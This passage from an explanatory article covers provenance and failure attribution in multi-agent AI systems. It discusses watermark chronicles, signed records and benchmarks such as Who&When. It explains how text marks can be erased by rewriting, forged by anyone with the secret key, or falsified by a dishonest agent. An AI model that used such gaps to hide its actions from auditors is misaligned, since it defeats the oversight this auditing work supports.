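They call this list a chronicle and write it as *x* = [*x*₁, …, *x*_T], where *x*ₜ is the number of the agent that acted at step *t*, or 0 if that step hasn't happened yet. If the planner is agent 1, the research agent is agent 2, the writer is agent 3, and the list has room for four steps, the three texts would contain [1, 0, 0, 0], [1, 2, 0, 0] and [1, 2, 3, 0].

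Each possible list of agent numbers has a code that marks part of the vocabulary, for example half of it. The agent's software adds a bonus δ to the scores of the marked tokens. At the next step, the software counts how many tokens in the text each list's code marks and picks the list with the highest count. It then adds the next agent's number to that list and marks the new text with the code for the longer list.

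With *n* agents and *T* steps, there are (*n* + 1)^*T* possible lists. A computer can quickly search the 15,625 lists for four agents and six steps, but ten agents and 20 steps give more than 10²⁰, far too many to search.

In the tests, two to four agents running the same one-billion-parameter Llama model took turns continuing the last paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Each chain had three to six steps of at most 150 tokens. Chang and Echizen ran 100 trials per setting. With δ at 2 or 3, the software recovered the order almost perfectly. With δ at 1, accuracy fell as the chains got longer, partly because an agent that misreads the list passes the mistake on.

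A stronger mark makes the text less fluent. At δ = 2, the probability of a marked token relative to an unmarked one rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which pushes the model towards words it wouldn't otherwise choose.

Chang and Echizen describe the chronicle as signed and time-stamped, but it contains no digital signature and records only the order of the steps. A dishonest agent could write any list. One agent without the software, or a person who rewrites the text, would erase the whole history. With link records, the manufacturer's signature on *R*₂ stays valid whatever the next company does.

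### A score instead of a yes or no

Suppose a key favours half the vocabulary, and 60 per cent of the tokens in marked text are favoured. A passage of *N* tokens from another source would contain 0.5*N* favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√*N*. Marked text of the same length would average 0.6*N*, which is 0.2√*N* standard deviations higher.

For a 25-token sentence, that difference is only one standard deviation. About one unmarked sentence in five would score at least as high, so an auditor who tried 1,000 keys on it would find around 200 that seemed to fit. For 400 tokens, the difference is four standard deviations, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 20,000 would score as high.

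A mark can therefore link a long passage to an agent, but the disputed part of the foundry report is a two-digit number. If somebody changed 79 to 97 by hand, the paragraph would keep the writer's mark with almost the same score, because a mark that survives editing can't also detect small edits.

| | Signed link record | Mark in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the check | valid or invalid | a score with an error rate |
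| Text copied without its records | nothing to check | still works on long passages |
| One digit changed | check fails | score barely changes |
| Text rewritten by another model | check fails | mark fades or disappears |
| Who can check it | anyone with the public key | anyone with the secret key |
| Who can imitate it | anyone with the private key | anyone with the secret key, including the auditor |

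The last row matters most in a dispute. Anyone who can check a mark can also forge one, as with a message authentication code, so the auditor could write a text in the reporting firm's name. A mark is more useful as a lead that could help an auditor decide which company to ask for the signed original.

### Writing an error and causing it

Even with every signature intact, the auditor may not know who is at fault. The reporting firm signed the figure of 97, but its writer agent may have copied it accurately from findings that took it from the vendor's database. The cause may also be an omission, such as the planner's failure to ask for a second source.

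Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure, but researchers don't all define "responsible" the same way. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from the first benchmark in the field. The test keeps everything before a step fixed, replaces the agent's action at that step with a correct one, and reruns the rest of the job. If the job now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. The earliest decisive error is the root cause.

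*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails.

The two definitions can assign fault for the same report to different companies. Suppose the vendor's database returned 97, the manufacturer's research agent repeated it, and the reporting firm published it. Correct findings from the research agent would have prevented the failure, so under the first definition the root cause is that agent, or the manufacturer's planner if a better request would have prevented the error. Under the second, the reporting firm is at fault, because its writer could still have checked the figure and failure became inevitable only when the firm released the report.

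Neither result identifies the vendor as the cause, although it supplied the false number. Jin and colleagues consider only actions by language models as possible root causes, which rules out a database. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses broader categories, including the environment and the source system, and lets a reviewer name one primary cause and several contributing ones. That would suit the foundry job better, because a reviewer could name the vendor as the primary cause and the agents that failed to check as contributors.

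### How often software finds the right step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, first proposed automating this work. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but accuracy for the exact step was only 14.2 per cent. They judged even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 unfit for practical use for this task.

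Newer models do better on this benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues named Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results in October for models that received only a prompt:

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
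| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long logs. A single long log therefore changes a score by 3.6 points, so the differences between these models mean little.

Specialised methods may improve on a plain prompt. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on a language model's internal activations. It found the faulty step more often than the strongest earlier method they compared it with, by 5.65 percentage points on the short logs and 9.19 on the long ones.

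Zheng and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the right step in 14.3 per cent of short logs. A simple classifier that read the same model's activations identified it in 47.6 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes information about the error that does not appear in its answers.

Some of this may come from the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in such tests. A classifier trained on these logs could learn where errors usually occur without recognising any of them, so the paper reports each score as its improvement over guessing from position alone.

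A high score for naming the agent at fault can also be misleading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of long logs but the right step in only 6.9 per cent, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. A company facing a claim for damages would have good grounds to object to such a finding.

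Near misses are common but mean little in short logs. *DeFA* (2026) tested one prompting method that found the exact faulty step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. In a nine-step log, always guessing the middle step comes within three steps of the fault for seven of the nine possible positions.

The original benchmark is also getting old. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its 184 failures all came from systems running GPT-4o, and newer agents may fail in other ways. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, includes single-agent logs that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes because methods already score close to the maximum on them. *DeFA* notes that some Who&When Pro cases have more than one acceptable answer.

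### What signed records could contribute

An investigator needs to know who produced each step, and signed records supply those names reliably. Nian and colleagues give some idea of what the names are worth. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the fault, then repeated the test with names recovered from the marks in the text. With a prompt that showed the whole log at once, the results were:

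| Names in the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| original names | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| names removed | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| names recovered from marks | 24.5% | 10.7% |

Signatures would restore the names exactly, but this would probably only return the model to its accuracy in the first row, where it blames the wrong agent almost half the time. Removing the names made little difference here to how often the model found the faulty step, but with a prompt that went through the log step by step, it lowered that score from 25.5 to 10.3 per cent.

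For a simple factual error, the auditor may not need a model's opinion and can instead search the signed texts for the first one that contains the 97. *AgentWebBench* (2026) applies a similarly mechanical rule to web searches. The fault lies with the agent that asked the question if it never contacted a source holding a correct document, and with the sources otherwise. Signed queries and replies would let an outsider apply such a rule to the foundry job without relying on either company's logs.

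Signed records would also help with the test that replaces one action and reruns the job. They can confirm that the auditor is starting from the texts the agents exchanged, provided somebody kept the texts as well as the hashes. The auditor still has to decide what the correct action would have been. Because runs of the same model vary, the auditor should also check how often the job succeeds without the correction. For example, a rise from two successes in ten runs to eight in ten would be reasonable evidence that the original action mattered, but a single success after the correction would prove little.

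When a model has read two sources, the signed records don't show which one it relied on. They also don't show whether the writer should have caught the error, which depends on what the manufacturer hired the reporting firm to do. The firm shares the blame if its contract required it to check every figure against a second source, even if the 97 came from the vendor's database, but it did its job if the contract asked only for a clear summary of the findings.
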